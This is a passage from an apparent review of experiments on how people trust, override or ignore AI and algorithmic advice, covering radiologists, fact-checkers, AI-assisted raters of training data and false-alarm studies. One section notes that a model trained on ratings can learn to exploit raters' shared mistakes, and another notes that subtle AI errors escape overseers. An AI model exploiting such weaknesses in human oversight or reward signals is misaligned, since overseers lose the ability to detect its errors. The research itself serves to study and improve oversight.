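The control group greatly overestimated the model, so some loss of confidence was justified. But it also overestimated people. Seeing the model's record lowered participants' estimate of the model by 18 points, while seeing their own record lowered their estimate of themselves by only 10. Those who saw both records still rated the model higher, on average, than themselves. Yet across the experiments, most people who had seen the model perform bet on the human. Participants gave their estimates after betting, so the bet may have influenced the estimates.

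Participants' confidence in their own forecasts also affected whether they chose the model. In another admissions experiment, some participants earned money for coming within 20 percentiles of the correct answer, a much easier target than others had. They were more confident in their own forecasts than participants with stricter targets. Their confidence in the model's forecasts was no lower, but they tended to choose the model less often.

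These participants were still engaged when they chose, since they had watched the forecasts and were weighing up what to do. But choosing their own forecasts over the model's had the same effect as disengagement, because the model's forecasts for the next ten applicants could not affect their bonus.

### One bad recommendation from a machine or a person

A fair test of whether people are harder on machines than on humans has to present the same bad advice from each. *Understanding algorithm aversion* (Prahl and Van Swol, 2017) did this in a forecasting experiment. Participants did not use human advice more than automated advice in general, but after receiving bad advice, they reduced their use of the automated advisor significantly more than their use of the human one.

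Quartz's *People dump AI advisors that give bad advice* gives figures from an earlier conference version. In the experiment, 160 students made scheduling forecasts for hospital rooms over 14 trials, with advice from either an "advanced computer system" or a specialist in operating room management. After faulty advice halfway through, use of the computer's advice fell from 70% to under 45%, while use of the specialist's fell by only about 5%. Quartz describes these as rates of consultation, but they may instead measure how much weight students gave the advice, as Prahl (2018) does in *Mortal Versus Machine*, the dissertation that includes this experiment. The direction of the result is therefore more certain than its size.

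The dissertation adds two more experiments. Across the series, people judged automated advisors more harshly than human ones after bad advice, and the difference was greater when the machine had replaced a human advisor. This could matter in workplaces where software takes over a colleague's role, because people may lose more trust in it after its first mistakes than they would in a system that had always been there.

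*To err is human, not algorithmic* (Renier, Schmid Mast and Bekbergenova, 2021) defines algorithm aversion as a harsher reaction to a machine's errors than to a human's. Under this definition, people can be averse to an algorithm that is worse than the human alternative. Dropping a bad algorithm would then be sensible, but keeping an equally bad human would show bias.

### Why a machine's errors might count for more

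One explanation is that people expect machines to be nearly flawless, so any error shocks them. In the larger airline experiment by Dietvorst and colleagues, the control group expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right and expected to get 17 right themselves. The true figures were 6 for the model and 2 for the participants. People who had seen the model's forecasts expected it to get about 15 right.

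But disappointment does not fully explain the choice, because people in every group still thought the model more likely than a human to make a perfect forecast. Even among participants who expected the model to make perfect forecasts more often than they would, 63% of those who had not seen it perform chose it, compared with 55% of those who had. Dietvorst and a colleague later suggested that people accept the greater variability of human forecasts for the chance of one that is almost exactly right, an explanation covered in Chicago Booth's *What Are Human Rights in an A.I. World?* These results also fit poorly with that explanation.

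People may also believe that humans learn from mistakes and machines do not. They would then treat an error as stronger evidence about a machine's future performance than about a person's. Participants in the 2015 experiments rated humans as better at learning from mistakes and at improving with practice. Average ratings ran from about 3.6 to 3.9 on a scale where 3 meant no difference and 5 meant that the human was much better. The researchers collected these ratings only for exploration and did not test whether the belief affected anyone's choice. To test that, they would have to keep the model's errors the same and vary whether people thought it could learn.

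A third explanation attributes the loss of trust to the type of error rather than to the machine. *People Avoid Algorithms (and Other People) After Seeing Them Make Blatant Mistakes*, by Müller-Trede, Sajons and Shvartsman, defines a blatant mistake as one that even people with little expertise confidently recognise. In four experiments, people relied less on an algorithm after seeing it make such mistakes. Blatant mistakes reduced reliance more than equally large ones that were harder to spot, both for a predictive model and for a language model. In the two experiments that compared algorithms with people, participants avoided a person who made a blatant mistake much as they avoided the algorithm. Another experiment, a direct replication of an influential earlier study, suggested that blatant mistakes also contribute to algorithm aversion in that study's setting.

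If this is right, people may lose trust in machines faster partly because machines' mistakes are easier to recognise. Overseers could then stop trusting an AI that makes silly but harmless errors and keep trusting one whose errors are rare, subtle and dangerous. Müller-Trede and colleagues also found that giving participants more expertise weakened the effect, so it may be smaller among specialists.

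An error on an easy task does not necessarily damage trust more than an error on a hard one. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 people ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams. The tool failed one, three or five times, on either the simplest diagrams or the most complex ones. Participants then bid to use the tool on new diagrams, with a 50-cent reward if it succeeded. Average bids fell from 27 to 24 to 21 cents as the number of errors rose, but failures on easy diagrams did not lower bids significantly more than failures on hard ones. Easy errors could still be more damaging when they are easier to notice. In this study, participants saw whether each diagram was right, so errors on complex diagrams were no harder to notice.

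The bids also suggest that people did not overreact to additional errors. If the tool kept succeeding at the rate participants had seen, the chance to use it was worth 45, 35 or 25 cents. The worst tool was worth 20 cents less than the best, but the average bid for it was only 6 cents lower. People undervalued the best tool most, bidding 18 cents less than it was worth. Participants had to write the tool's instructions themselves, so doubts about their own skill may explain part of the shortfall.

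### When people prefer the algorithm

Before they see any errors, people often favour algorithms. *Theory of Machine* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2017) reports six experiments in which lay people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. This effect, which the paper calls algorithm appreciation, appeared in numerical estimates about an image and in forecasts of song popularity and romantic matches. Researchers asked to predict the result expected the opposite.

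This result is more consistent with the 2015 experiments than the two names suggest. In those experiments, participants who had not seen the model perform were more confident in its forecasts than in a human's, but this preference disappeared once they saw its record. An organisation that introduces an AI may therefore begin with staff who trust it too much, and some of them may later trust it too little.

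Whether people prefer AI or humans also depends on the task. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), a meta-analysis in *Psychological Bulletin*, combined 442 results from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. It sorted the results by whether people thought the AI was more capable than humans at the task and whether they thought the task required attention to an individual's circumstances. When people thought the AI was more capable and individual attention was unnecessary, they preferred the AI by 0.27 standard deviations. Otherwise, they preferred humans by 0.50 standard deviations.

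That pattern suggests that people would resist advice about a patient or a family more than a forecast of passenger numbers, even if the systems were equally accurate. People also showed a stronger preference for AI in what they said than in what they did, so surveys may overstate how readily they will use it. Resistance seems to be weakening. Experiments published since 2020 find, on average, a smaller preference for humans than those from the previous decade.

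### Language models that argue for wrong answers

A language model can generate arguments for its wrong answers, whereas a statistical model only gives a number. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people learn to distrust a language model that keeps misleading them. Participants answered 30 questions on science, logic and probability, each with two possible answers. They then discussed five of the questions with an advisor, for up to five minutes each.

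The advisor was a language model from OpenAI or, in part of the fourth experiment, another participant. Following the researchers' instructions, the advisor argued for the right answer in all, two or none of the first four conversations, and always argued against the participant's own answer in the fifth. The table shows how many participants switched to the advisor's answer in the fifth conversation.

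| Experiment and advisor | Told the right answer after each conversation? | Advisor right 4 times out of 4 | Right 2 times | Never right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, language model | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2, language model | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3, language model | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3, language model | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 4, language model | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4, human | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

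A bad record significantly reduced people's reliance on the language model only when they were told the right answers. Switching rates are lower in the third experiment because the last question was the one each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, so everyone who switched gave up a right answer.

Even with feedback, people learned less than they could have. When a question has only two possible answers, an advisor that is always wrong is as useful as one that is always right, because people can choose the answer it didn't give. Yet 61% of participants in the first experiment switched to the answer of an advisor that had been wrong all four times.

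The fourth experiment partly repeats the pattern Prahl and Van Swol found. After two errors, the language model lost 35 points of influence and the human advisor lost only 6, a drop that was not statistically significant. But a language model that had been wrong half the time still persuaded about as many people as a human who had always been right, so its errors removed its advantage over humans without making people prefer a human.

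Jones and colleagues told participants only that they were talking to "an advisor". Nearly all of those talking to the language model guessed that it was an AI, but so did 53% of those talking to a person. The language model's messages were also about four times as long. The comparison therefore reflects how the advisors argued as well as what participants thought they were talking to.

People's stated trust does not reliably predict their behaviour. In the second experiment, participants recognised that the always-wrong advisor had erred more often than the always-right one, but followed both equally. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, found a similar gap. Participants rated language models as more trustworthy and convincing than human advisors, but their donations did not differ by whether they had consulted an AI, a person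 or nobody.

*Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) studied people's experiences with false statements by language models. In the study, 49% said their trust was unchanged, 20% reported a small drop and 31% a significant loss. Some in the last group had not known that such errors occurred until the survey showed them one, which is a reason for caution about surveys of trust after errors.

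### Whether trust recovers

In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) tracked participants' trust in a simulated AI over 60 questions in a betting game. The questions were invented, so participants could not know or look up the answers. The AI answered each question and stated how confident it was. Participants judged whether the answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on their judgement, and then learned the truth. The AI was normally right 70% of the time and less confident when it was wrong. After ten such questions, some participants saw a run of wrong answers given with high confidence before the AI returned to normal.

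| Confidently wrong answers | Average bet up to question 40 | Average bet after question 40 | Correct judgements up to question 40 | Correct judgements after question 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.6¢ | 6.8¢ | 92% | 92% |
| 1 | 6.2¢ | 6.4¢ | 87% | 88% |
| 3 | 5.9¢ | 5.9¢ | 84% | 82% |
| 5 | 5.4¢ | 5.3¢ | 86% | 90% |
| 7 | 5.5¢ | 5.5¢ | 80% | 86% |
| 9 | 5.6¢ | 5.8¢ | 72% | 84% |

After the AI gave five confidently wrong answers, participants' bets remained low over the 45 normal questions that followed. The drop after one such answer was not statistically significant. This does not contradict the finding that one piece of bad advice reduces trust in a machine, because these participants had already seen the AI make errors with low confidence, and only the misplaced confidence was new to them.

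Participants' skill at judging the AI recovered better than their willingness to bet. Those who saw nine confidently wrong answers improved from 72% to 84% correct judgements, but their average bet hardly rose. They were betting on their own judgement of each answer, so a low bet may reflect doubt about their ability to read the AI's confidence, not just distrust of the AI. This caution lowered earnings. After the bad run, participants who had seen five wrong answers earned about 4.0 cents per question, compared with 5.3 cents for those who had seen none.

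The conditions in this game were unusually good for trust to recover. Unlike a clerk who closes alerts unread, participants had to consider every answer and immediately learned whether it was right.

### Experiments that screen out inattentive people

Researchers usually remove inattentive participants before analysing an experiment. Dietvorst and colleagues excluded 77 and 217 people from their two online experiments for failing a check on whether they were reading the instructions. Jones and colleagues excluded 31 people from their third experiment for failing attention checks and another 17 for averaging less than five seconds per response. This screening makes sense for studying how people weigh advice, but it removes the behaviour that matters for silent disengagement and leaves a sample more attentive than many workplaces can expect their staff to be.

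The participants who remained were mostly students or online workers, and none had a duty to oversee the AI. They lost at most a small bonus if they rejected good advice, and nobody was harmed if they accepted bad advice. Doctors who dismiss alerts face much higher stakes and more competing demands. The admissions experiments took about 20 minutes and the betting game about 7, so they cannot show how months of advice affect habits.

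The experiments therefore provide better evidence about how people decide to reject advice than about how they stop reading it. Rejecting advice could lead people to stop reading it, for example if a nurse concludes after several bad alerts that a system is unreliable and later closes its alerts out of habit. None of these experiments followed participants long enough to see that happen. An experiment designed to detect it would run for weeks, let participants choose whether to open the advice, and occasionally change the advice to see whether their responses changed too.

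## Experiments on experts and raters who underuse AI help

People also discount AI advice when they haven't seen the AI make a striking error. In several experiments, experts and paid raters received help from an AI that was usually more accurate than they were. They used its advice, but often too little or in the wrong cases.

### Radiologists and an AI that outperforms most of them

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) asked 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays of past patients. For each abnormality, the radiologist gave a probability that it was present and said whether to treat or follow up. The researchers randomly varied whether the radiologist also saw the patient's clinical history, an AI's probabilities, both or neither. The AI was trained on about 224,000 X-rays but had no access to clinical histories.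 Most of these conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers scored everyone against the average judgement of five experienced chest specialists.

Most participants saw each patient only once. Another 33 radiologists assessed the same 60 patients four times, once with each combination of information, with at least two weeks between sessions. A further 35 assessed 50 patients without the AI and then with it. These repeated assessments show how the AI changed a radiologist's opinion of the same X-ray.

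The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, so most of them would have done better by copying it. Seeing its predictions moved their probability estimates 18% closer to the AI's but did not make them more accurate on average. The predictions helped when the AI was confident that an abnormality was absent, but this gain was offset by lower accuracy when the AI was uncertain. Access to clinical history, by contrast, reduced the radiologists' average error by 4%.

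Laziness and open distrust are poor explanations for why radiologists underused the AI's help. Radiologists spent about 4% longer on a case when they had the AI's predictions, and a randomly assigned bonus for accuracy made no significant difference. In a survey at the end, only 16% called the AI inaccurate. They were not disengaged either, since their answers changed with the AI's predictions.

### Underweighting the AI and counting evidence twice

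To find out what went wrong, Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists with an ideal Bayesian, someone who revises probabilities exactly as the laws of probability require. They worked with odds, the probability that a condition is present divided by the probability that it is absent. In their model,

log odds after seeing the AI = b × evidence from the AI + d × log odds before seeing it

The evidence from the AI is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the AI's prediction if the patient has the condition divided by its probability if the patient does not. An ideal Bayesian has b = d = 1 and counts only the evidence not already in her own reading. A radiologist underweights the AI if b is smaller than d.

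Underweighting alone cannot explain the harm. Someone who updates her beliefs in the right direction, but not far enough, changes her decision only when the ideal Bayesian would too. The AI would then help less than it should, but never make her decisions worse.

The harm can arise if radiologists treat the AI's evidence as independent of their own, although both come from the same X-ray. Suppose that 10% of patients have a condition, and a faint shadow leads a radiologist to put this patient's chance at 30%. The AI also gives 30% because of the same shadow, so its prediction adds nothing and she should stay at 30%. If she treats the prediction as independent evidence, she moves up to 62%, because the AI's figure is three times the usual rate. Even if she gives the AI only the small weight that the researchers estimated, she moves to 40%.

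The researchers fitted versions of the model with and without this mistake. To estimate what an ideal Bayesian would conclude, they trained software to predict the specialists' judgement from the radiologist's unaided probabilities and the AI's. In the version that fitted best, by a wide margin, radiologists made both errors. They treated the AI's evidence as independent of their own and gave it a weight of 0.26, compared with 0.88 for their own. Only this version reproduced the harm from uncertain predictions. Given these errors, the researchers calculate that most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who does not see its prediction.

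### Fact-checkers who overrode a confident AI

Two of the same economists, Nikhil Agarwal and Alex Moehring, also ran the fact-checking experiment in which people made less effort when the AI was confident. They and their colleagues asked 1,501 people to judge 30 statements each from a database based on Wikipedia. Participants saw the AI's probability that a statement was true, could search the web, and earned more for accurate answers. They learned the right answer after each statement. The researchers had adjusted the AI's probabilities to match its record, so about 95% of the statements it rated at 95% were true. Participants had to show they understood this before they began.

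Participants judged 73.5% of statements correctly, almost the same as the AI's 73.3%. When the AI put the probability that a statement was true near 50%, participants were right 62% of the time, so they had useful information of their own. But when it gave a probability below 33% or above 69%, they did worse than if they had followed it. In an interview by Krass (2025), *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings–and How to Fix Them*, Moehring describes it as puzzling that people sometimes overrode the AI even when it gave a probability of 95%.

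People may underuse AI help because they overestimate the reliability of their own information, a bias called overconfidence, or because they underestimate the reliability of the AI's, which is called AI neglect. The researchers couldn't tell from a single override which bias caused it, so they had to know how good people's own information was.

In a second stage with new participants, one condition hid the AI's assessments and gave only the overall share of true statements. Comparing those participants' answers with the truth showed how strong people's own evidence tended to be. The researchers then compared this distribution of evidence with the answers people gave when they saw a particular AI assessment. They assumed that stronger private evidence for a statement always produces a higher answer, so someone at the 90th percentile of private evidence should have given the answer at the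 90th percentile. By matching the two distributions in this way and adjusting for changes in effort, they inferred how people combined their own evidence with the AI's.

Compared with an ideal Bayesian, participants reacted far too strongly to their own evidence and only slightly too weakly to the AI's. Correcting this overconfidence in their own evidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, compared with 2.2 points from correcting everything. Correcting only the underreaction to the AI would add 0.1 points. The raw answers were also overconfident, since 29% of the statements that participants called definitely false were true.

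The radiologists had the opposite problem. An example using the weights estimated in the two studies shows how different errors can lead to the same override. Suppose a statement or diagnosis starts with a 50% chance of being true. A person's own evidence points to a 10% chance, and independent evidence from an AI points to 95%.

| Person | Weight on the AI | Weight on own evidence | Resulting chance of truth |
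|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal Bayesian | 1 | 1 | 68% |
| Fact-checker | 0.8 | 1.6 | 24% |
| Fact-checker, overconfidence corrected | 0.8 | 1 | 54% |
| Fact-checker, AI neglect corrected | 1 | 1.6 | 36% |
| Radiologist | 0.26 | 0.88 | 24% |
| Radiologist, AI neglect corrected | 1 | 0.88 | 73% |

Both people end at 24% and override the AI. They would look the same in a log of overrides, but they need different help. The fact-checker mainly needs to learn how often her own evidence misleads her, and the radiologist needs to learn how reliable the AI is. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that professionals may understand their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs overrate themselves and are more open to it. The two experiments used different tasks, so they cannot establish this.

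Underuse reduces accuracy more as AI improves. The researchers also tested GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, on a sample of the statements. With web access, it judged 86.4% correctly. They predict that people who saw its assessments and made the final decision would reach only 83.0% if they responded to a given probability as participants had in 2024. With the original AI, people's involvement raised accuracy on the same sample slightly, from 73.3% to 74.1%. The prediction does not account for the possibility that people would defer more to the new model if they knew how much better it is.

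### Ten clinicians, one AI and very different responses

Averages can hide people who hardly use an AI and people who always follow it. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) asked ten clinicians to estimate gestational age (how far a pregnancy had advanced) from ultrasound images. Each judged 65 images unaided, 65 with an AI's estimate, and 65 with the estimate and an explanation that compared parts of the image with parts of the AI's training images.

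The clinicians' average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 with the AI's estimates. With explanations added, it was 14.3 days, but this further change was not statistically significant. The AI's own average error was 9.4 days, so the clinicians would have done better still by copying its estimates. They gave the AI's advice an average weight of 0.65 without explanations and 0.71 with them.

Clinicians varied widely in how often they agreed with the AI. One agreed with it on 29% of images before seeing explanations and 37% afterwards. Another went from 49% to 98%, while a third fell from 97% to 69%. Two agreed with it on every image in both stages. Always following the AI was sensible because it was much more accurate than they were, but they would have produced the same record by approving its estimates without looking at the images.

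Explanations made some clinicians more accurate and others less so. Nothing the researchers knew beforehand, including age and experience, predicted who would benefit. One participant wrote that the explanations "made me lose interest in what the algorithm thought", which sounds like the start of disengagement.

After trying the AI, clinicians also became less comfortable using machine learning for this task in their own practice. Their average comfort rating fell from 4.30 to 3.50 on a scale from 1 to 5, even though the AI had cut their errors by a third. This is weak evidence of a general pattern because the study had only ten participants and no comparison group, the fall was barely statistically significant, and clinicians do not normally date pregnancies by eye.

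### Raters who judge AI output with AI help

Developers face the same problem when they pay people to rate AI output for training. As models improve, raters find errors harder to spot, so developers give them another AI to help, hoping that the person and the AI will catch different mistakes.

An early version was OpenAI's CriticGPT, a language model that writes critiques of computer code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), contractors reviewing code written by ChatGPT received these critiques and could keep, edit or delete each comment. They often deleted some. Their reviews were more thorough than those they wrote alone, and contained fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints than CriticGPT's own. The deletions helped remove these errors, so at least some of them were justified.

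In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) tested AI help for raters recruited online to check the accuracy of sentences written by Google's Gemini model. Their AI fact-checker searched the web, quoted evidence, reasoned about it and gave a verdict. On 1,918 sentences, the AI was right 87.7% of the time and individual raters were right 75.1% of the time. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, it scored 60.5%, while a majority vote of raters scored 71.3%. Sending only those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

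The researchers then tested nine forms of help on the difficult sentences. Only one significantly improved overall accuracy, from 67.3% to 73.3%. It showed raters the search results and selected quotations, but not the AI's reasoning or verdict. This evidence raised raters' accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the AI's verdict was right, and did not lower it when the verdict was wrong.

Adding the reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to 86% when the AI was right, but made raters significantly less accurate than unaided raters when the AI was wrong. The gains and losses roughly cancelled out. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes the extreme case, in which a rater who is "spoon-fed" a persuasive answer always defers and the human check loses its value.

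Two other forms of help made no detectable difference to raters' accuracy, whether the AI was right or wrong. One showed only search results, and the other showed two AI arguments for opposite verdicts. Jain and colleagues say that raters may have ignored them, and note that the paired arguments contained twice as much text as any other form. But raters who read the opposing arguments carefully and found them equally convincing would produce the same result, so it isn't possible to tell from accuracy alone which happened.

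The researchers offered some raters a bonus equal to their hourly pay for reaching 80% accuracy, but overall accuracy did not rise significantly, with or without help. Practice changed the results more. In a later round, unaided raters scored 82.7% on the full set of sentences. On the difficult sentences, the evidence no longer helped raters, and the full output with a verdict and confidence score made them less accurate. Help that works for new raters may therefore need replacing as they improve.

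### What reaches the training signal

Raters who ignore AI help rate no better than they would without it. They still approve mistakes that people cannot find unaided, and training rewards those mistakes. OpenAI's researchers looked for such mistakes in ChatGPT training data that a first rater had called "flawless". When CriticGPT reported a problem in an answer, a second person who reviewed it with the critique found a serious fault in 24% of cases. Without critiques, second raters gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. Selection may explain part of the difference, because the 24% figure covers only answers that CriticGPT had criticised.

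If raters follow the help when it is wrong, their mistakes become more alike. Suppose three raters each mislabel 30% of answers independently. A majority vote is wrong on 21.6%. If all three copy an AI that is wrong on 30%, the vote is wrong on 30% too. The raters also agree on every answer, which a developer could mistake for a sign of quality. The labels would still be recorded as human even though the judgements came from the AI.

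Shared mistakes can do more damage in training than scattered ones, because a model can learn to exploit them. For example, if the assistant always accepts a certain kind of false citation, a model trained on the ratings is rewarded for producing it. McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that critics could introduce consistent new biases that make training worse. Training separate models with and without the critiques was too expensive, so they assumed that catching more bugs would lead to better models.

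## Experiments on false alarms and rare problems

The radiologists and raters in those experiments had AI help on every case. Other systems sound an alarm only when they detect a problem, and people who hear too many false alarms may respond slowly to the next one or not at all. Psychologists call this the cry-wolf effect, and Shlomo Breznitz wrote a book about it in 1984. *ATC Signaling Systems* (Ruskin, Corvin and Rice, 2020), a review for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), describes operators who ignore or disable alarms they consider too unreliable.

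### Responding as often as alarms are true

In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave 138 students a demanding hand-eye task and interrupted it with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students responded to roughly the same share of alarms as were true, which is known as probability matching. The other 10% responded to all of the alarms or none of them.

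Matching is a poor strategy if all the alarms look alike. Suppose that 100 alarms sound and 25 are true.

| Alarms answered | True alarms answered | True alarms missed | False alarms answered | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 25 | 0 | 75 |
| 25 at random | 6.25 | 18.75 | 18.75 | 62.5 |
| All | 25 | 0 | 75 | 25 |

Ignoring every alarm gives the most correct decisions, but that is little comfort if a true alarm means a fire. Let a missed true alarm cost m times as much as a wasted response, and let r be the share of alarms that the person answers. Then

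cost = 25m(1 − r) + 75r

This cost changes at a constant rate as r rises, so it is lowest at one end of r's range. The person should ignore every alarm if m is below 3 and answer every alarm if m is above 3. If m is 10, ignoring all of them costs 250, matching costs about 206 and answering all of them costs 75. Matching has the lowest cost only when m is exactly 3, where all three options tie.

*Probability matching in choice under uncertainty* (2016) found that people match even with money at stake and no pattern to exploit. This weakens the defence that people match because they are looking for a pattern in the alarms. Many participants rated always choosing the likelier option as better once they read a description of it, which suggests that they had matched by intuition. Answering a few alarms could still help people find out whether the system has improved, but that would not require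 matching.

Averages can exaggerate how common matching is. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, had 56 students do arithmetic while running quality control in a simulated chemical plant. A red light served as an alarm for a faulty container, and the students chose whether to send the container for rework. The share of alarms that were correct was 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%, depending on the group. Average response rates rose with that share, much as they would if students were matching. But of the 35 students whose alarms were correct half the time or less, 16 ignored more than 90% of the alarms, 16 answered some, and three answered nearly all. When 70% or 90% of alarms were correct, 16 of 21 students answered almost every one.

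### What changes when people can check

Those students could not check whether an alarm was true. In a second experiment, Manzey and colleagues let 80 other students open a reading that showed whether it was. Checking took about eight seconds, during which they could not do the arithmetic.

The cry-wolf effect almost disappeared. Even when nine in ten alarms were false, students checked most of them, and they made the right decision on 98% of alarms. When seven in ten alarms were true, they made the right decision on 82%, because they accepted more alarms without checking. Because they checked more, students whose alarms were true half the time or less completed fewer arithmetic tasks, about 61 on average compared with 75 in the first experiment.

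Making each check take about 14 seconds changed little, but adding another task had a larger effect. With the extra task, students whose alarms were true only 10% of the time ignored most of them, and three of the 12 ignored over 90%. Students whose alarms were true 30% of the time still checked most of them.

A high share of false alarms therefore makes people stop attending only if they also lack the means or time to check the alarms. Where nobody can check, Manzey and colleagues suggest automating the response if most alarms are true. If most are false but missing a real problem would be disastrous, they recommend firm orders to respond to every alarm, like those airline pilots have for collision warnings.

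### Acting on an alarm and relaxing in its absence

An alarm system also gives information when it is silent, so Joachim Meyer, an engineering researcher, separated two responses to it. In *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler define compliance as the tendency to take the action an alert calls for. They use reliance more narrowly than usual, to mean the tendency not to act as long as there is no alert.

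In principle, compliance should depend on how often alarms are right, and reliance on how often silence is right. The hospital detector whose alerts were correct only 8% of the time gave no alert for about 892 of its 1,000 patients, and was right about 891 of them. A doctor therefore has good reason to doubt its alerts but almost none to doubt its silence. If she becomes too lax about checking patients without alerts, the alert log will not show it, because a patient the detector misses generates no alert.

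In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) tested whether false alarms damage only compliance and misses only reliance. They published the experiment as a journal article in 2007. Thirty-two students used a joystick to track a moving target while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. They had to press a key if the reading left a safe range, which happened in 40 of the 80 trials. Three of the four groups had an aid that spoke when it detected an unsafe reading. Two of these aids were right in 60% of trials, one because of false alarms and the other because of misses. The students knew which kind of error to expect.

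| Aid | False alarms | Missed failures | Seconds to respond to a true alarm | Sensitivity to failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.91 | 3.03 |
| Perfect | 0 | 0 | 0.41 | 3.20 |
| Prone to misses | 0 | 32 | 0.37 | 2.61 |
| Prone to false alarms | 32 | 0 | 1.69 | 2.04 |

The time for the group without an aid is for the same failures. Sensitivity measures how well students told failures from normal readings, and 0 would mean they could not tell them apart.

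Misses affected only reliance. Students with the miss-prone aid responded to its alarms as quickly as students with the perfect one. But they watched the gauge closely when the aid was silent and went along with only 5% of its misses. Watching the gauge took attention from the joystick task. Their average tracking error before any failure or alarm was 182, compared with 98 for students with the perfect aid and 131 for those with no aid.

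False alarms affected both behaviours. Students responded more slowly to true alarms than people with no aid, and they wrongly agreed with 35% of the false ones. Their tracking error was also high, at 243, because they kept looking at the gauge when the aid was silent, even though silence always meant there was no problem.

Dixon and colleagues offer three possible reasons for this effect on reliance. Frequent alarms may disrupt the other task by grabbing attention. People may also notice false alarms more than misses and come to distrust the whole system, or they may look at the gauge early to be ready for the next alarm. Manzey and colleagues found no obvious sign that false alarms reduced reliance, but they had not designed their experiments to detect such an effect. They list the experiment by Meyer and colleagues among the evidence against full independence.

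The students whose aid was prone to false alarms did not disengage. They responded to 93% of true alarms, apparently after double-checking the gauge, and they monitored more than they needed to. This was a mild test of the cry-wolf effect, because more than half of their alarms were true and they could always see the gauge.

### Missing what seldom appears

A reviewer who searches every item without an alarm tends to miss a larger share of faults when faults are rare. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searched for targets in images somewhat like airport X-rays. They missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. The Boston radio station WBUR (2011) reported, based on Wolfe's laboratory results, that a typical searcher would miss about four of 20 bags with weapons in a stack of 40, but eight or nine of the same 20 in a stack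 of 1,000.

Wolfe and colleagues proposed that people who keep finding nothing end each search sooner. In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, Fleck and Mitroff asked whether these people miss the target because they don't see it or because they see it but press the wrong key. Twenty young adults looked for a tool among pictures of other objects. The researchers told them to treat the task like airport security and not to answer "absent" automatically. Half of the participants could press a key to correct their previous answer.

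| Images containing a tool | Tools missed without the correction key | Tools missed with it |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 10% |

With the correction key, rarity no longer had a statistically significant effect. People had often noticed the tool just after answering. An "undo" button might therefore let reviewers reverse some hasty approvals of AI output, provided they have looked at the output.

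Fleck and Mitroff doubted that the same haste explained mistakes in radiology, where a reader may spend 30 to 90 seconds on a scan. A later study of mammogram readers by Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe suggests that experts who search more slowly also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. According to *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*, participants missed 30% of cancers in the clinical setting, where cancer is rare, but 12% of the same cancers when the researchers made cancer common.

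The rarity of a particular kind of target also matters. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of searches from a mobile game about airport screening. Players found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Players also had fewer chances to learn what the rarest items looked like, which may account for part of the gap. Someone who catches an AI's common errors every day may still be likely to miss a kind that appears once a year.

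These searchers were still examining the images and basing their answers on them. In the formula for reported failures, rarity lowers the chance of detection even if reviewers examine every item. Suppose reviewers of AI output missed errors at the same rates as Fleck and Mitroff's participants without the correction key. If the AI made errors in 10% of 10,000 outputs, reviewers would miss 190 of the 1,000 errors. If the error rate fell to 2%, they would miss 62 of 200. The better AI would be safer, but undetected errors would fall by only 67%, while total errors fell by 80%. Seeded errors could narrow this gap by making faults less rare for the reviewer.

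### Air traffic controllers who did not need the alarm

A conflict alert warns an air traffic controller that two aircraft are about to come closer than the rules allow. *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) tested for the cry-wolf effect among controllers at work, using flight tracks around 495 of these alerts, 45% of which were false. Centres with more false alerts had more alerts without a response, but the study found no evidence that controllers there neglected true alerts or responded to them late. Controllers often changed an aircraft's course before the alert appeared.

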